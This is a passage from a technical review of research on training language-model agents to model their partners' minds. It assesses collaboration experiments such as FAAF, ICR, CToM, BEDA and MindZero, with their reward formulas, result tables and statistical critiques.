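| Without description (B) | 74.0 | 53.6 | 79.2 | 70.4 | 68.6 | 60.8 |
| With description (A) | 73.2 | 54.2 | 73.4 | 70.8 | 72.2 | 74.8 |
| Both (A + B) | 75.6 | 79.6 | 76.0 | 72.8 | 73.7 | 75.1 |

On the card puzzle, the version that ignores the description does as well as the one that uses it, or better. On the simulated Weights Task, using the description adds 14 points against PPO and much less against the others. Combining the terms helps most against IPO on the card puzzle, where the win rate rises by about 25 points. But the combined loss also requires each margin to move only about half as far, so it changes the strength of training as well as the information. I would not conclude from this table that FAAF works because of the described beliefs.

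The PPO column also looks odd. PPO trained its model to score well with this same reward model, yet it still lost about three-quarters of its comparisons with full FAAF. The PPO model was probably a weak baseline.

### When partners change the intervention

All of these scores rate an intervention before anyone has responded to it. In *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate*, Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy (2025) let the conversation continue after the intervention. Language models play the group members, and the trained model plays an intervention agent that prompts them to reflect. The three researchers had also presented a workshop paper on the approach, *Let's Roleplay*.

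Their theory starts from the fact that people rarely take a suggestion exactly as its speaker meant it. An ordinary Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of sequential choice: an agent picks an action, the action changes the state of the world, and the agent collects a reward. A Modified-Action MDP adds a step in which something changes the action before it takes effect. Here the partners do the changing:

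P(a given s) = sum over a′ of π_I(a′ given s) × π_C(a given s and a′)

The intervention agent π_I proposes a′ in state s, and the collaborators π_C turn it into a.

Suppose a group has chosen A and 4. The agent could say "flip the 7", which would succeed 90% of the time if the group understood that the 7 should replace the 4. Or it could ask what the 4 would tell them, which would succeed 70% of the time if they thought it through. A policy that ignores whether the group takes a message as intended would choose the suggestion. But suppose the group takes the suggestion as intended only 40% of the time, and otherwise adds the 7 to its existing choice, which is wrong because A, 4 and 7 is not the smallest set. If it takes the question as intended 80% of the time, the suggestion succeeds 36% of the time and the question 56%, so the question is better.

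Nath and colleagues prove that DPO and IPO produce policies that are optimal only when nobody modifies the actions. The proof is correct within its scope, but it is a weaker objection to those methods than it seems. If training scores an intervention by what the group does afterwards, the partners become part of the environment and the score already reflects their misreadings. The training data for this experiment partly worked this way, because the simulated collaborators replied to each candidate intervention and scored its effect on their progress.

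The theorem does not favour FAAF either, so any advantage has to be shown by experiment. Nath and colleagues write that FAAF explicitly models how partners reinterpret interventions, but its loss has no term for π_C.

### Results from the role-play

Each trained agent took part in 50 ten-turn dialogues per task and intervened in every turn. Separate copies of GPT-4o-mini played the collaborators. In a three-page conference version with the same results, Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy (2026) name GPT-4o instead. The researchers ran a standard condition and a resistant one, in which they instructed the collaborators to acknowledge each intervention but leave it out of their next action.

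GPT-4o read the dialogues and extracted what the group agreed on. For the card puzzle, the table shows how often groups reached exactly the right answer. For the Weights Task, it shows the number of propositions in the final common ground, reduced according to the error rate. The behaviour-cloning agent imitates whole sequences of GPT-4o's interventions.

| Agent | Card puzzle, standard | Card puzzle, resistant | Weights Task, standard | Weights Task, resistant |
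|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.355 | 0.283 | 3.57 | 3.49 |
| PPO | 0.409 | 0.382 | 3.25 | 4.50 |
| Behaviour cloning | 0.369 | 0.474 | 4.81 | 3.84 |
| DPO | 0.418 | 0.428 | 4.91 | 5.33 |
| IPO | 0.352 | 0.391 | 3.29 | 3.64 |
| FAAF | 0.485 | 0.526 | 4.58 | 7.82 |

The reported standard errors of about 0.01 understate the uncertainty in FAAF's lead on the card puzzle. Fifty yes-or-no outcomes would give a standard error of about 0.07, so the calculation probably treats turns or participants from the same dialogue as independent. FAAF's lead over DPO in the standard condition is 0.067, which could easily be chance. Its lead on the resistant Weights Task is much larger and less likely to be chance.

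Greater agreement did not mean greater accuracy in either task. On the standard card puzzle, groups with DPO built slightly more common ground than groups with FAAF (0.209 against 0.201 on a scale from 0 to 1) but solved the puzzle less often. On the standard Weights Task, an average of 16.6% of the propositions in the DPO groups' common ground were wrong, compared with 7.1% for FAAF. Training an agent on agreement alone would not have favoured FAAF's behaviour.

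The strangest result is that groups told to disregard the FAAF agent did better than groups that were free to listen to it. Nath and colleagues suggest that the resistant collaborators kept restating the agent's claims and gradually settled on them. That is possible, but the instruction may also have made the collaborators reason more independently, in which case the interventions would explain little of the gain. A group with no intervention agent would have helped to settle this. Without one, the comparison ranks six agents but doesn't show that any of them is better than having no agent.

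### Collaboration without a belief estimate

In a companion experiment, *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration*, Nath and Krishnaswamy (2025) reverse the roles by training the collaborators and keeping the intervention agent fixed. They want a collaborator that uses good suggestions and resists bad ones. For example, if the cards are U, S, 8 and 9 and the agent proposes flipping the 8, the collaborator should still choose U and 9.

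Their method, Interruptible Collaborative Roleplayer (ICR), never asks the model to describe what anyone believes. It adds a second KL penalty to ordinary PPO:

J = expected task reward − λ_H × KL(π(given s) ‖ π_ref(given s)) − λ_I × KL(π(given s) ‖ π(given s′))

Here s is the situation including the agent's suggestion, and s′ adds a notice that the suggestion will definitely not improve performance. The second KL term, which the researchers call counterfactual regularisation, penalises the model if its reply depends on whether it has seen the notice.

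Suppose the model chooses U and 8 with probability 0.7 after the agent's bad suggestion, but with probability 0.2 when it also reads the notice. If the only alternative is U and 9, the divergence is about 0.58, and with λ_I = 0.2 the model loses about 0.12 in reward. If it chooses U and 9 with the same probability whether or not it reads the notice, it loses nothing.

The penalty is the same whether a model accepts excellent advice or nonsense purely on trust. Adopting a suggestion on its merits incurs no penalty, because the suggestion is visible in both versions. The model has to learn from the task reward which suggestions have merit. Setting λ_I therefore involves a trade-off, and of the values tested in training on the card puzzle, 0.2 worked better than 0.01 or 1.

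Nath and Krishnaswamy did not reward common ground, because in early trials rewarding consensus had often made the groups' answers less correct. They tested each method in 100 dialogues per task, with GPT-4o as the intervention agent. In the "no-press" version, the collaborators could only state positions from a fixed list.

| Method | Weights Task, conversation | Weights Task, no-press | Card accuracy, conversation | Card accuracy, no-press |
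|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.97 | 6.04 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| DPO | 9.56 | 7.60 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| IPO | 7.64 | 6.80 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| PPO | 7.37 | 7.81 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| ICR | 14.06 | 10.87 | 0.88 | 0.85 |

The Weights Task score multiplies the size of the common ground by the share that is correct, so a group can raise its score by agreeing on more or making fewer mistakes. ICR groups also did better on a separate count that ignores correctness. On propositions that order blocks by weight, they covered about 0.13 of the possible total, while other groups covered about 0.05. So common ground grew without a reward for it, at least in this task.

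The card puzzle offers weaker support. Its "common ground gain" is the number of distinct solutions considered during the dialogue minus the number proposed at the start. ICR scores highest, at 3.35, but a group could consider many solutions and agree on none. The measure also shouldn't be negative if the total includes the opening proposals, yet behaviour cloning scores −0.13.

Several controls on 50 dialogues per task help to explain the gains. Hiding the suggestions from ICR collaborators cut their Weights Task score to 7.23, so they hadn't simply learned to ignore the agent. Training with ordinary PPO on prompts that sometimes included the notice, but without the extra penalty, gave 8.34, which suggests the penalty itself matters. Replacing GPT-4o with an untrained Llama-3-8B as the intervention agent gave 8.45, so much of ICR's success came from having a strong partner. Two untrained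 copies of GPT-4o, one in each role, reached 15.23.

None of the controls supplied deliberately misleading advice, which would have directly tested whether ICR collaborators can recognize and disregard it. The collaborators also worked only with similarly trained peers. Such models are likely to interpret a phrase the same way, so they may reach common ground without having to understand a different mind.

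These experiments give little reason to think that the two tasks involved require an explicit belief estimate. ICR did well without one, and FAAF without its belief description did about as well against DPO as FAAF with it. The two methods train different roles, so their scores can't be compared directly. Both tasks also make it fairly easy to do well without tracking beliefs, because everyone can see the same cards or blocks. A collaborator who reasons correctly about the evidence will often help the group whatever the others think. That wouldn't be enough to help the MapTask follower, whose map lacks the second meadow.

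### Groups with private information

*CRAFT* (Nath, VanderHoeven and Krishnaswamy, 2026) tests language models on a task where reasoning about shared evidence isn't enough. It adapts the Lego puzzle with three directors and a builder. The target is a structure of 21 to 25 blocks on a three-by-three grid, and each director sees one wall of it. A block can look small to one director and large to another, because a wall may show only one end of the block.

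In each of 20 turns, one to three directors reason privately and then send a public message. The builder places or removes one block, or asks for clarification. Nath and colleagues give the builder a list of moves guaranteed to make progress. This helps distinguish bad instructions from bad building, but it may let a group advance on instructions that would have left a human builder unsure what to do.

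Their account of good communication contains a theory-of-mind estimate. A speaker should weigh each possible message by how naturally it comes to mind and by how likely the listener is to recover its meaning:

P(message) ∝ P_base(message) × P_listener(meaning given message)

If "put the red one there" has a base probability of 0.7 but conveys the right move 20% of the time, its weight is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. A precise instruction with a base probability of 0.3 and a 90% chance of success has a weight of 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, so the speaker should choose the precise instruction about twice as often. With three directors, the listener combines all the messages, so two clear descriptions of the same corner may help less than one clear description and a vague remark about a block that nobody else can see.

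Separating private reasoning from public messages makes it possible to locate a failure. One language-model judge checks whether a director has interpreted its own view correctly. Others assess whether its message accounts for what the group knows and whether the messages together give the builder enough information. A director may reason well and still say the wrong thing, which is close to Riemer and colleagues' distinction between predicting a partner and adapting to one.

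Across 15 models, stronger reasoning did not reliably produce better coordination, and better individual messages did not guarantee a better structure. Some groups fell into what the researchers call "correction spirals". CRAFT trains no model, so it can't show whether training on belief estimates would help. But its results are evidence against judging an intervention in isolation, as the first FAAF experiment did, because a good message can still add nothing that the group lacks.

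### Simulated partners and real ones

Large, controlled comparisons cost less with simulated groups than with people. The role-play experiment covers six agents, two tasks and two conditions in about 1,200 dialogues, while the Weights Task has ten recorded human groups. The researchers can also start different agents from the same point, or change a single instruction and run everything again.

The weakness is that one family of models fills most of the roles.

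| Experiment | Source of training data | Trained model | Partner | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAAF | GPT-4o | Llama-3-8B | None | GPT-4o, and a reward model trained on its preferences |
| Role-play | GPT-4o | Llama-3-8B | GPT-4o-mini or GPT-4o | GPT-4o |
| ICR | GPT-4o | Llama-3-8B | GPT-4o and similarly trained collaborators | A language model, or direct calculation in no-press |

The trained model and its judge always come from different model families, which rules out the simplest kind of favouritism. But the trained model learned what counts as a good intervention from GPT-4o, and in the role-play it talks to GPT models while another GPT model scores it. An agent could therefore do well by saying things that tend to persuade GPT models. The no-press version of ICR protects against this best, because a fixed formula scores the collaborators' choices, and ICR keeps its lead in that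 version. CRAFT also calculates its building scores directly from the board, although language models judge the messages.

Using a different judge would not show how people respond to being interrupted. An intervention in every turn would try most people's patience, but none of the role-play measures penalizes the agent for this. In Nath and colleagues' sample dialogue, the agent questions the group three times in a row and a simulated collaborator thanks it for the nudge. The resistant condition is no closer to human behaviour, since its collaborators politely disregard every suggestion, good or bad. A person is more likely to take the first question seriously, lose patience by the third and miss an important one.

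## Experiments with simulated users: predicted replies that guide revision

A collaborator could do well on the group tasks in the Colorado State role-play without tracking anyone's beliefs. An assistant that works for one person has a harder job, because that person usually knows things about the task that the assistant does not. In Collaborative Theory of Mind (CToM), Zeng and colleagues' method for this setting, the assistant predicts a simulated user's reply to each draft without ever describing what the user believes.

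### One turn, step by step

The assistant starts each turn with a plan of two or three sentences, then picks one of three actions. It can ask a question, which goes straight to the user. It can commit, which submits the last draft the user saw and ends the conversation. Or it can draft, which starts a hidden loop:

1. The assistant writes a complete answer.
2. It writes the reply it expects, in the user's own voice.
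3. A fixed set of rules labels the predicted reply as satisfied or unsatisfied.
4. If the label is "unsatisfied", the assistant writes a new draft and returns to step 2. Otherwise it shows the draft. After three revisions it shows whatever it has.

The predicted reply determines whether the assistant revises, and it stays in the assistant's context during revision. The assistant gets no other instruction about what to fix. In one example, the assistant asks about tone, drafts an article, predicts a complaint about a weak section on Ultron, and rewrites the article before showing it to the user. The user accepts the first draft they see. Given the same request, an assistant without this loop of prediction and revision writes three long drafts and needs two corrections.

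Predictions guide only the drafting, not the choice between asking, drafting and committing, which Zeng and colleagues leave to future work. CToM therefore doesn't test the friction papers' central idea, that a model should use an estimate of its partner's mind to decide when to ask.

### Training on replies to discarded drafts

To learn to predict replies, the assistant needs to know how the user would have answered each draft, but the user sees only one draft per turn. Zeng and colleagues therefore send each discarded draft to the simulated user after the conversation ends and record the response as a counterfactual reply. If the assistant discards two drafts and shows a third, the training data include two counterfactual replies and one real one. This would be very hard to do with people, who would have to comment on every rejected draft without letting one affect how they read the next.

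The simulated user's prompt differs between the two kinds of reply. When it comments on a second discarded draft, the prompt also contains the first draft and the assistant's guess at its reaction, neither of which is included when it replies to a draft in the conversation itself.

The prediction loss is the negative log-probability of the user's reply, divided by the reply's length in tokens and averaged over drafts. It joins the GRPO loss, which learns from the outcome of whole conversations:

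L = L_GRPO + η × λ × L_pred

Here λ is 0.1, and η is a cap that Zeng and colleagues recompute at every update:

η = min(1, ‖gradient of L_GRPO‖ / (2 × ‖gradient of λ × L_pred‖))

The cap is needed because the prediction loss provides feedback on every token of a reply, while GRPO uses one number per conversation, so prediction could dominate training. Suppose the GRPO gradient has a norm of 1 and the weighted prediction gradient has a norm of 4. Then η = 1 / (2 × 4) = 0.125, which reduces the prediction gradient's norm to 0.5, half that of the GRPO gradient. If the weighted prediction gradient had a norm of only 0.4, the fraction would be 1 / (2 × 0.4) = 1.25, so η would be 1 and the prediction gradient would be unchanged.

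Accurate prediction earns no reward of its own. The reward for a conversation is

R = task score − 0.01 × effort

Effort runs from 0 to 1. Half of it depends on the number of turns, 40% on the length of the assistant's visible messages and 10% on the length of the user's messages. The effort penalty has a weight of only 0.01, but it matters a lot whenever task scores tie, because GRPO rescales rewards within each group. Suppose all four conversations in a group solve a maths problem, two with an effort of 0.2 and two with 0.4. Their rewards differ by 0.002, but their advantages are as large as if two had solved the problem and two had failed.

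Because the reward excludes prediction accuracy, the assistant gains nothing by steering the user towards predictable replies. But the reward still shapes the predictions, because GRPO updates the tokens of predicted replies along with everything else the assistant writes. If predicting a groundless complaint happens to lead to a useful revision, GRPO makes that prediction more likely next time. Only the prediction loss counteracts this, by training the assistant to predict what the user would really say.

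### Scores in maths, coding and writing

The assistant is Qwen3-8B, and the larger Qwen3-32B simulates the user. The simulated user has information that the assistant lacks: the correct answer in maths, the full specification in coding, and the author's notes in writing. It may point out a mistake or answer a question, but it may not give the assistant the material itself.

The maths test has 365 hard competition problems, and the assistant succeeds if any of up to four visible messages contains the right answer. The coding test has 114 Python tasks, scored by the share of unit tests the program passes. The writing test has 117 articles, scored by ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the wording matches a reference article in the same order. The table gives scores out of 100 with their standard errors.

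| Method | Maths | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, simple prompt | 69.1 ± 2.0 | 34.0 ± 3.2 | 13.7 ± 0.4 |
| Plain GRPO, simple prompt | 74.1 ± 1.7 | 48.9 ± 3.2 | 17.9 ± 0.3 |
| CToM | 79.6 ± 1.7 | 51.1 ± 3.1 | 19.1 ± 0.5 |
| CToM without effort penalty | 82.2 ± 1.6 | 54.4 ± 3.2 | 19.2 ± 0.4 |
| CToM without prediction training | 77.8 ± 1.8 | 47.0 ± 3.1 | 18.0 ± 0.4 |
| CToM with neither | 77.2 ± 1.8 | 48.1 ± 3.2 | 18.1 ± 0.4 |

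CToM beats plain GRPO in all three domains, although its 2.1-point lead in coding is smaller than either method's standard error. Dropping the effort penalty raises the scores further but makes the assistant's visible output 15% to 61% longer.

### What the comparisons isolate

Plain GRPO is a weak control because it lacks the revision procedure as well as the prediction training. In coding and writing, the GRPO assistant is prompted to ask questions until it is ready and then submit a complete answer, which ends the conversation. After training, it always submitted its article in the first turn. CToM can show provisional drafts. It averaged 4.9 turns in writing, and the simulated author named the most important fault in each draft. Several rounds of comments should bring an assistant closer to the reference article, so CToM's lead of 1.2 points is modest.

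The version of CToM without prediction training is a much fairer control because it keeps the prompt, the hidden loop and the reward. It still writes predicted replies, but it isn't trained to make them match what the user says. In maths it scores 3.7 points above plain GRPO, so the procedure accounts for about two-thirds of CToM's 5.5-point lead there. In coding it scores 1.9 points below plain GRPO, so the procedure alone doesn't explain any of CToM's advantage there.

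Prediction training can be tested with and without the effort penalty, which gives six comparisons. The errors below are calculated from the reported errors, assuming the two models' results are independent.

| Domain | Gain from prediction training, with effort penalty | Gain without effort penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 1.81 ± 2.42 | 4.97 ± 2.38 |
| Coding | 4.07 ± 4.39 | 6.31 ± 4.48 |
| Writing | 1.05 ± 0.67 | 1.11 ± 0.53 |

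None of these gains is convincing alone, and only two are more than twice their error, but all six are positive. If prediction training made no difference and each comparison were a coin toss, all six would be positive one time in 64. The errors may also be too large, because both models faced the same tasks and a task-by-task comparison would remove some of the noise. However, Zeng and colleagues trained each version only once, and DPO's results on MapTask showed how much scores can vary between runs. Repeating CToM's runs a few times would show whether gains of this size are reliable.

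Even a reliable gain would have more than one possible explanation. The prediction loss trains an 8-billion-parameter model on tens of thousands of comments from a model four times its size that is given the correct answer or the specification. In maths, such a comment may name the step that went wrong. The version without prediction training learns only from the score. The gain could therefore come from training on a better-informed model's comments, and in that case it would count as theory of mind only in a loose sense. A useful control would train on the same comments but remove the hidden loop, so that predictions could no longer trigger revisions.

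### User effort and forced questions

With the effort penalty, prediction training reduced the number of user replies by 8% in coding (2.78 to 2.57) and 17% in writing (4.69 to 3.89). This fits the idea that the assistant fixes problems before the user has to mention them. Without the penalty, prediction training reduced replies in coding but raised them slightly in writing, from 4.79 to 5.00.

In maths, the effect depends on the measure. Zeng and colleagues count replies only in conversations where the user replied at least once, and by that count CToM takes 2.24 replies against 2.28. Over all maths conversations, CToM takes slightly more turns than the version without prediction training (1.78 against 1.66) and shows the user nearly twice as much text. None of these measures includes the hidden drafts, which the user never reads but may have to wait for.

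Zeng and colleagues also tested what happens when the assistant asks more questions. They added a bonus for keeping the choice of action unpredictable, which raised the share of questions in all three domains and lowered every score:

| Domain | Share of questions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0% → 22.1% | 79.6 → 72.6 |
| Coding | 2.9% → 20.6% | 51.1 → 48.9 |
| Writing | 32.7% → 46.1% | 19.1 → 18.8 |

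Three further runs, without prediction training or the effort penalty, showed the same pattern. This is good evidence against rewarding questions for their own sake, which was the weakness of the original 2025 friction formula. It is little evidence about well-chosen questions, because the bonus favours randomness regardless of what the assistant needs to know. There is also almost nothing to ask in maths, because the problem is fully stated and the user won't reveal the answer, and each question uses up one of only four turns.

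CToM's tendency to draft instead of asking questions also suits this simulated user. In coding, the user compares each program with the specification and reports the most important mismatch it can find, so a draft gets information from the user as a question would. The MapTask giver couldn't make this kind of comparison because the follower's map was hidden. An assistant that relies on its partner to catch mistakes is likely to handle silent divergence poorly.

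### Are the predictions any good?

Zeng and colleagues compare each predicted reply with the real one by word overlap, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Maths | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 11.9 | 14.0 | 10.5 |
| CToM without prediction training | 14.0 | 12.8 | 15.8 |
| CToM | 19.7 | 43.8 | 35.8 |

When GPT-4o-mini judged whether the two replies had the same substance, CToM also scored highest, at 46.6, 47.1 and 41.7, against 29.9, 30.4 and 33.0 without prediction training. So the assistant learned something about this user from the prediction loss, not from the reward.

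Some of what the model learned is probably trivial. In maths, the share of predictions that scored zero because a prediction or reply was missing or empty fell from 28% before training to about 2% after. In coding, the simulated user has instructions to reply "ok" to a program that appears correct, so a model can earn full marks for overlap on those turns by predicting "ok".

The accuracy figures also cover only the last prediction in each turn, which is about the draft that the user saw. They leave out the predictions that matter most, the earlier ones that led the assistant to discard a draft and revise it. Zeng and colleagues use counterfactual replies to discarded drafts in training, so the same technique could measure whether the assistant rejects the right drafts.

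Maths answers reportedly improve more between the first draft and the shown draft when the model has had prediction training. This is more direct evidence that the predictions help. However, each model revises its own drafts, and a model with worse first drafts has more room to improve.

Zeng and colleagues use crude rules to decide from a predicted reply whether the assistant should revise its answer. They built the rules from phrases in 35,159 maths replies and 23,407 writing replies, all from the simulator. A reply counts as dissatisfied if it contains a question mark or a word such as "wrong", "still" or "instead". In the maths set, the rules flag 95.6% of replies to wrong answers and 19.6% of replies to right ones. They would probably do worse with people. For example, a user who liked a draft might reply "Perfect, can I send it today?", and the assistant would rewrite the draft because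 of the question mark.

In writing tasks, the revision rules may make little difference, because the simulated author is instructed to name a fault in any draft it sees. An accurate prediction is therefore almost always a complaint, and an assistant that predicts accurately would revise until it reached the limit. Any benefit must then come from the content of the predicted complaint.

### Dependence on one simulated user

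Every CToM test uses the same simulator used in training. No people took part, and Zeng and colleagues call a study with people the most important next step.

A language model that plays a user tends to be more helpful than a real user. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on a benchmark of tasks that combine conversation with software tools. The same GPT-5.5 agent succeeded with 63.6% of real users but with 82.4% to 84.4% of users played by three leading models. One remedy is to train a model to behave like a user instead of prompting an assistant to play one. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) introduced this approach with UserLM-8b, an 8-billion-parameter model.

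The choice of simulator also affects what an assistant learns. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of one small assistant that differed only in the simulated user they practised with. One simulator was a model prompted to play a role, as in CToM. Another was the same model fine-tuned on messages people had written to chatbots. Language models scored the resulting conversations out of 100.

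| Assistant | Tested with role-playing user | Tested with fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.5 | 60.9 |
| Trained with role-playing user | 88.5 | 72.9 |
| Trained with fine-tuned user | 88.7 | 82.5 |

Training with the role-playing user improved the assistant's results by 20 points with that user but by only 12 with the other simulated user. The benefit disappeared with human participants, who preferred the role-play-trained assistant to the untrained one 50.6% of the time. They preferred the assistant trained on the fine-tuned user to the untrained one 58.1% of the time. Using a larger model to role-play the user didn't help significantly, even when Suh and colleagues used Qwen3-32B, which plays the user in CToM.

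Their results are less worrying for maths and coding, where the two kinds of simulator led to assistants of about the same quality on a separate benchmark. The largest gap was in creative writing. If CToM follows the same pattern, its writing result is the least likely to replicate with human users.

Results from other work are mixed. In *Not Every User Says It All* (2026), assistants trained with GRPO on fully informative users lost about 11 points when the user withheld some information. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) reports that fine-tuning agents with more varied simulated users raised task success with real users by 23%. But training with a prompted simulator doesn't always produce bad habits. The dialogue policy in *Unlocking Proactivity in Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) improved with all six simulators in its transfer test, including one so strict that the base models almost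 never persuaded it.

CToM probably depends more on its simulator than these methods do. They learn from how a conversation turns out, while CToM also learns to reproduce the simulator's replies word by word and bases its satisfaction rules on the simulator's phrasing. Testing the trained assistant with a second simulator would take few resources and show how much of the gain is specific to Qwen3-32B.

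### Is a predicted reply a belief?

A predicted reply is a theory-of-mind estimate in the broad sense, but it need not involve a belief. In the case of the vast meadow, a giver could predict the follower's mistaken "okay" exactly and still not notice the misunderstanding. CToM's rules would label that reply as satisfied.

The task also affects how much the assistant needs to know about the user to predict their reply. In maths, the simulated user objects when the answer is wrong, so the assistant can predict an objection mostly by checking its own work. In coding and writing, the user has requirements that the assistant hasn't seen. To predict a specific complaint, the assistant needs at least a good guess about what this user wants, which is much closer to theory of mind.

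Evidence from real users suggests that their replies leave out much of what they think. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) pairs people's conversations with AI systems with their reports of what they were thinking. The reported thoughts contained information that the messages did not, and they were hard for leading models to infer. Using these thoughts also improved predictions of what users did next, so a model that tracked them might predict replies better too. However, reporting a thought may change it, and *ThoughtTrace* acknowledges that expecting to explain oneself could sharpen or polarise a user's reasoning.

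*HumanLM* (Wu, Choi et al., 2026) trains user simulators to produce hidden states, such as a stance or an emotion, before replying. A language model scores whether each state is consistent with what the real user wrote. This makes the states explicit, but the evidence for them is still the real user's reply.

Phan and colleagues use a simulated user's private thoughts to teach an assistant. After each turn, a coaching model reads the thought and the user's next message and writes a short note on how the assistant could have done better. A copy of the assistant then rereads the original reply with the note in view, and training reinforces each token with a weight of

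g = σ(β × (log-probability with the note − log-probability without it))

If β = 1 and the note raises a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the weight is 0.75. If the note lowers it from 0.2 to 0.1, the weight is 0.33. This method teaches the assistant to answer as though it had known the user's reaction in advance, rather than to predict the reaction as CToM does. Coaching raised the average score from 29.5 to 31.1 across nine simulated users that were new to the assistant. However, the thoughts come from a model, and the comparison doesn't separate their effect from the effect of the user's next message.

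### Explicit beliefs that limit what a model says

BEDA takes the opposite approach to CToM: it estimates beliefs explicitly and leaves the language model untrained. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BEDA*, start with a fixed list of statements about the task. One estimator gives the probability that a statement E is true, and another gives the probability that the partner knows it. The system then chooses statements by one of two rules, where ε is a small tolerance:

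Alignment: P(E) ≥ 1 − ε and P(partner knows E) ≥ 1 − ε

Adversarial: P(E) ≥ 1 − ε and P(partner does not know E) ≥ 1 − ε

With ε = 0.1, a statement that is true with probability 0.95 and known to the partner with probability 0.92 passes the alignment rule. If the partner knows it with probability 0.3, it passes neither rule. The language model writes the reply from the chosen statements. Only the estimators, small classifiers built on the text encoder BERT, are trained.

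The alignment rule is odd for a cooperative task because it selects what the partner already knows, so a speaker who followed it strictly would never tell the partner anything new. The implementation is more sensible. In the mutual-friend task, the statements are about what the partner currently suspects, such as the friend's hobby. The model checks these suspicions against its own list and can also mention other facts. As in MindDial, the beliefs are given to the model as input, with a filter on which ones are included.

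The table gives the percentage of games in which both players found the mutual friend. Chain of thought means the model reasons in writing before it replies.

| Language model | No beliefs | Chain of thought | MindDial | BEDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 10.7 | 32.6 | 24.3 | 41.1 |
| GPT-4 | 75.0 | 77.9 | 76.0 | 82.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.8 | 62.2 | not tested | 70.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.3 | 29.8 | not tested | 31.9 |
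| Qwen2.5-14B | 55.7 | 62.3 | not tested | 64.1 |

Li and colleagues report that BEDA scores 9.3 points higher on average than using no beliefs, but most of this gain comes from GPT-3.5. The no-belief scores for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 match those in the MindDial paper, so they may come from that paper's runs, with different prompts or model versions. For the other three models the average gain is 2.9 points, and Qwen2.5-7B does slightly worse with BEDA. BEDA beats chain of thought with all five models, by 5.0 points on average.

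The adversarial rule applies to a game in which a homeowner tries to mislead a burglar about which container holds a valuable object. BEDA raised the homeowner's success rate with all seven language models, by 5.0 to 20.6 points. (The paper's text and its table disagree about which models had the smallest and largest gains.) BEDA also beat a version that received random beliefs, which shows that the content of the estimates matters. Li and colleagues report that BEDA reached the most valuable deals in a third task, a negotiation over camping supplies, although its estimator was right only 74% of the time there, compared with about 90% in the other two tasks.

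All of these scores exclude outputs in the wrong format, which could inflate the scores of methods that make more formatting errors. The partners are language models, and the system is given the list of possible statements, so it doesn't have to do the hard task of identifying what there is to disagree about. Li and colleagues also used a model to produce the correct answers for training the mutual-friend estimator, by asking a GPT-3.5 player after each message what it currently believed.

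## Experiments that use the inferred mental state as the reward

BEDA and CToM use estimates of a partner's mental state to choose or revise what they say. Other researchers use the estimate itself as a reward or selection criterion. This is attractive because an estimate can give feedback on a single turn, even when nobody can measure the success of the whole conversation.

These experiments differ in what they reward. Some reward the model when a predictor expects the partner to react in a certain way, and some when the model's account of the partner's goals or beliefs is accurate. Others have the model write down mental states before it speaks, then train it on those descriptions that led to good conversations.

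### Rewarding a predicted reaction

The earliest of these experiments uses Dungeons & Dragons, a role-playing game in which a Dungeon Master narrates a story and guides the players through it, often by hinting. In *I Cast Detect Thoughts*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2022) trained a model to write the Dungeon Master's lines. If the Dungeon Master mentions movement in the bushes, a player will probably make a "perception check", a dice roll that decides whether the character spots anything. The data contain 23 types of check, so the player's reaction is fairly easy to define and predict.

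The team built about 47,000 dialogues from a web forum where people play by posting in turn. They used GPT-3 to infer the Dungeon Master's intent from each dialogue, including the player's next move, and trained a second model to propose intents without seeing that move. They trained a third, the player model, to predict the player's next check from the dialogue and the Dungeon Master's line. It was right about 71% of the time, compared with about 76% for people who tried the same task.

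The reward is 1 if the predicted check matches the one the intent requires, and 0 otherwise. The player model predicts an action without describing any belief, and Zhou and colleagues call this a limited form of theory of mind.

Three raters judged whether each line was fluent, continued the same story and gave the player any guidance. They also wrote down the check they thought the player would make next. Nobody played the game with the trained model. According to the abstract, the full system was three times as likely to fulfil the Dungeon Master's intent as ordinary text generation. The results section gives a similar figure for a stricter measure, the number of lines that met all of the criteria.

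That comparison combines two changes, because the ordinary model had neither the stated intents nor the reward. Adding intents alone raised the share of lines with guidance by more than 50%, and the share that matched the right action by more than 30%. Adding the reward then produced 40% more lines that gave guidance and led to the intended action, even though the rewarded model was a quarter of the size. Its lines were less fluent, which could be due to its smaller size or the training.

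One set of sample outputs suggests how the reward worked. The intent is to hint that Kif, a druid, should use his abilities to sense whether anyone is inside some houses. The model trained without the reward writes that Kif senses nobody, while the one trained with it repeats the intent almost word for word, telling Kif that he can sense whether anyone is there. That wording is likely to get a matching action, but it is no longer a hint. An order to make a perception check would probably earn the full reward too, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their models don't distinguish orders from subtle guidance.

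### Rewarding an accurate inference

In *MindZero*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) reward a model for explaining a person's actions. Their experiments involve no conversation. In one task, a person gathers objects in a simulated home, and an assistant has to work out the person's goal early enough to fetch some of them.

The training data have no labels for the person's goals. The model lists several possible goals, m₁, m₂ and so on, and gives each a probability q. GRPO then trains it with the reward

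R = sum over goals of q × [log P(actions given m) + log P(m)] − sum over goals of q × log q

P(actions given m) is the probability that a person with goal m would act as this person did, estimated by a planning program or a large language model. P(m) is how plausible the goal was before considering those actions. The final term is the entropy of the list, which rewards the model for keeping several goals under consideration.

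Suppose the product of the two P terms is 0.06 for setting the table and 0.02 for loading the dishwasher. The reward is highest, at −2.53, when the model gives these goals probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, the correct probabilities if no other goal is possible. Complete confidence in setting the table gives −2.81, and an even split gives −2.67. The formula therefore rewards the model for expressing the right amount of uncertainty, which is useful for an assistant that has to decide when to step in.

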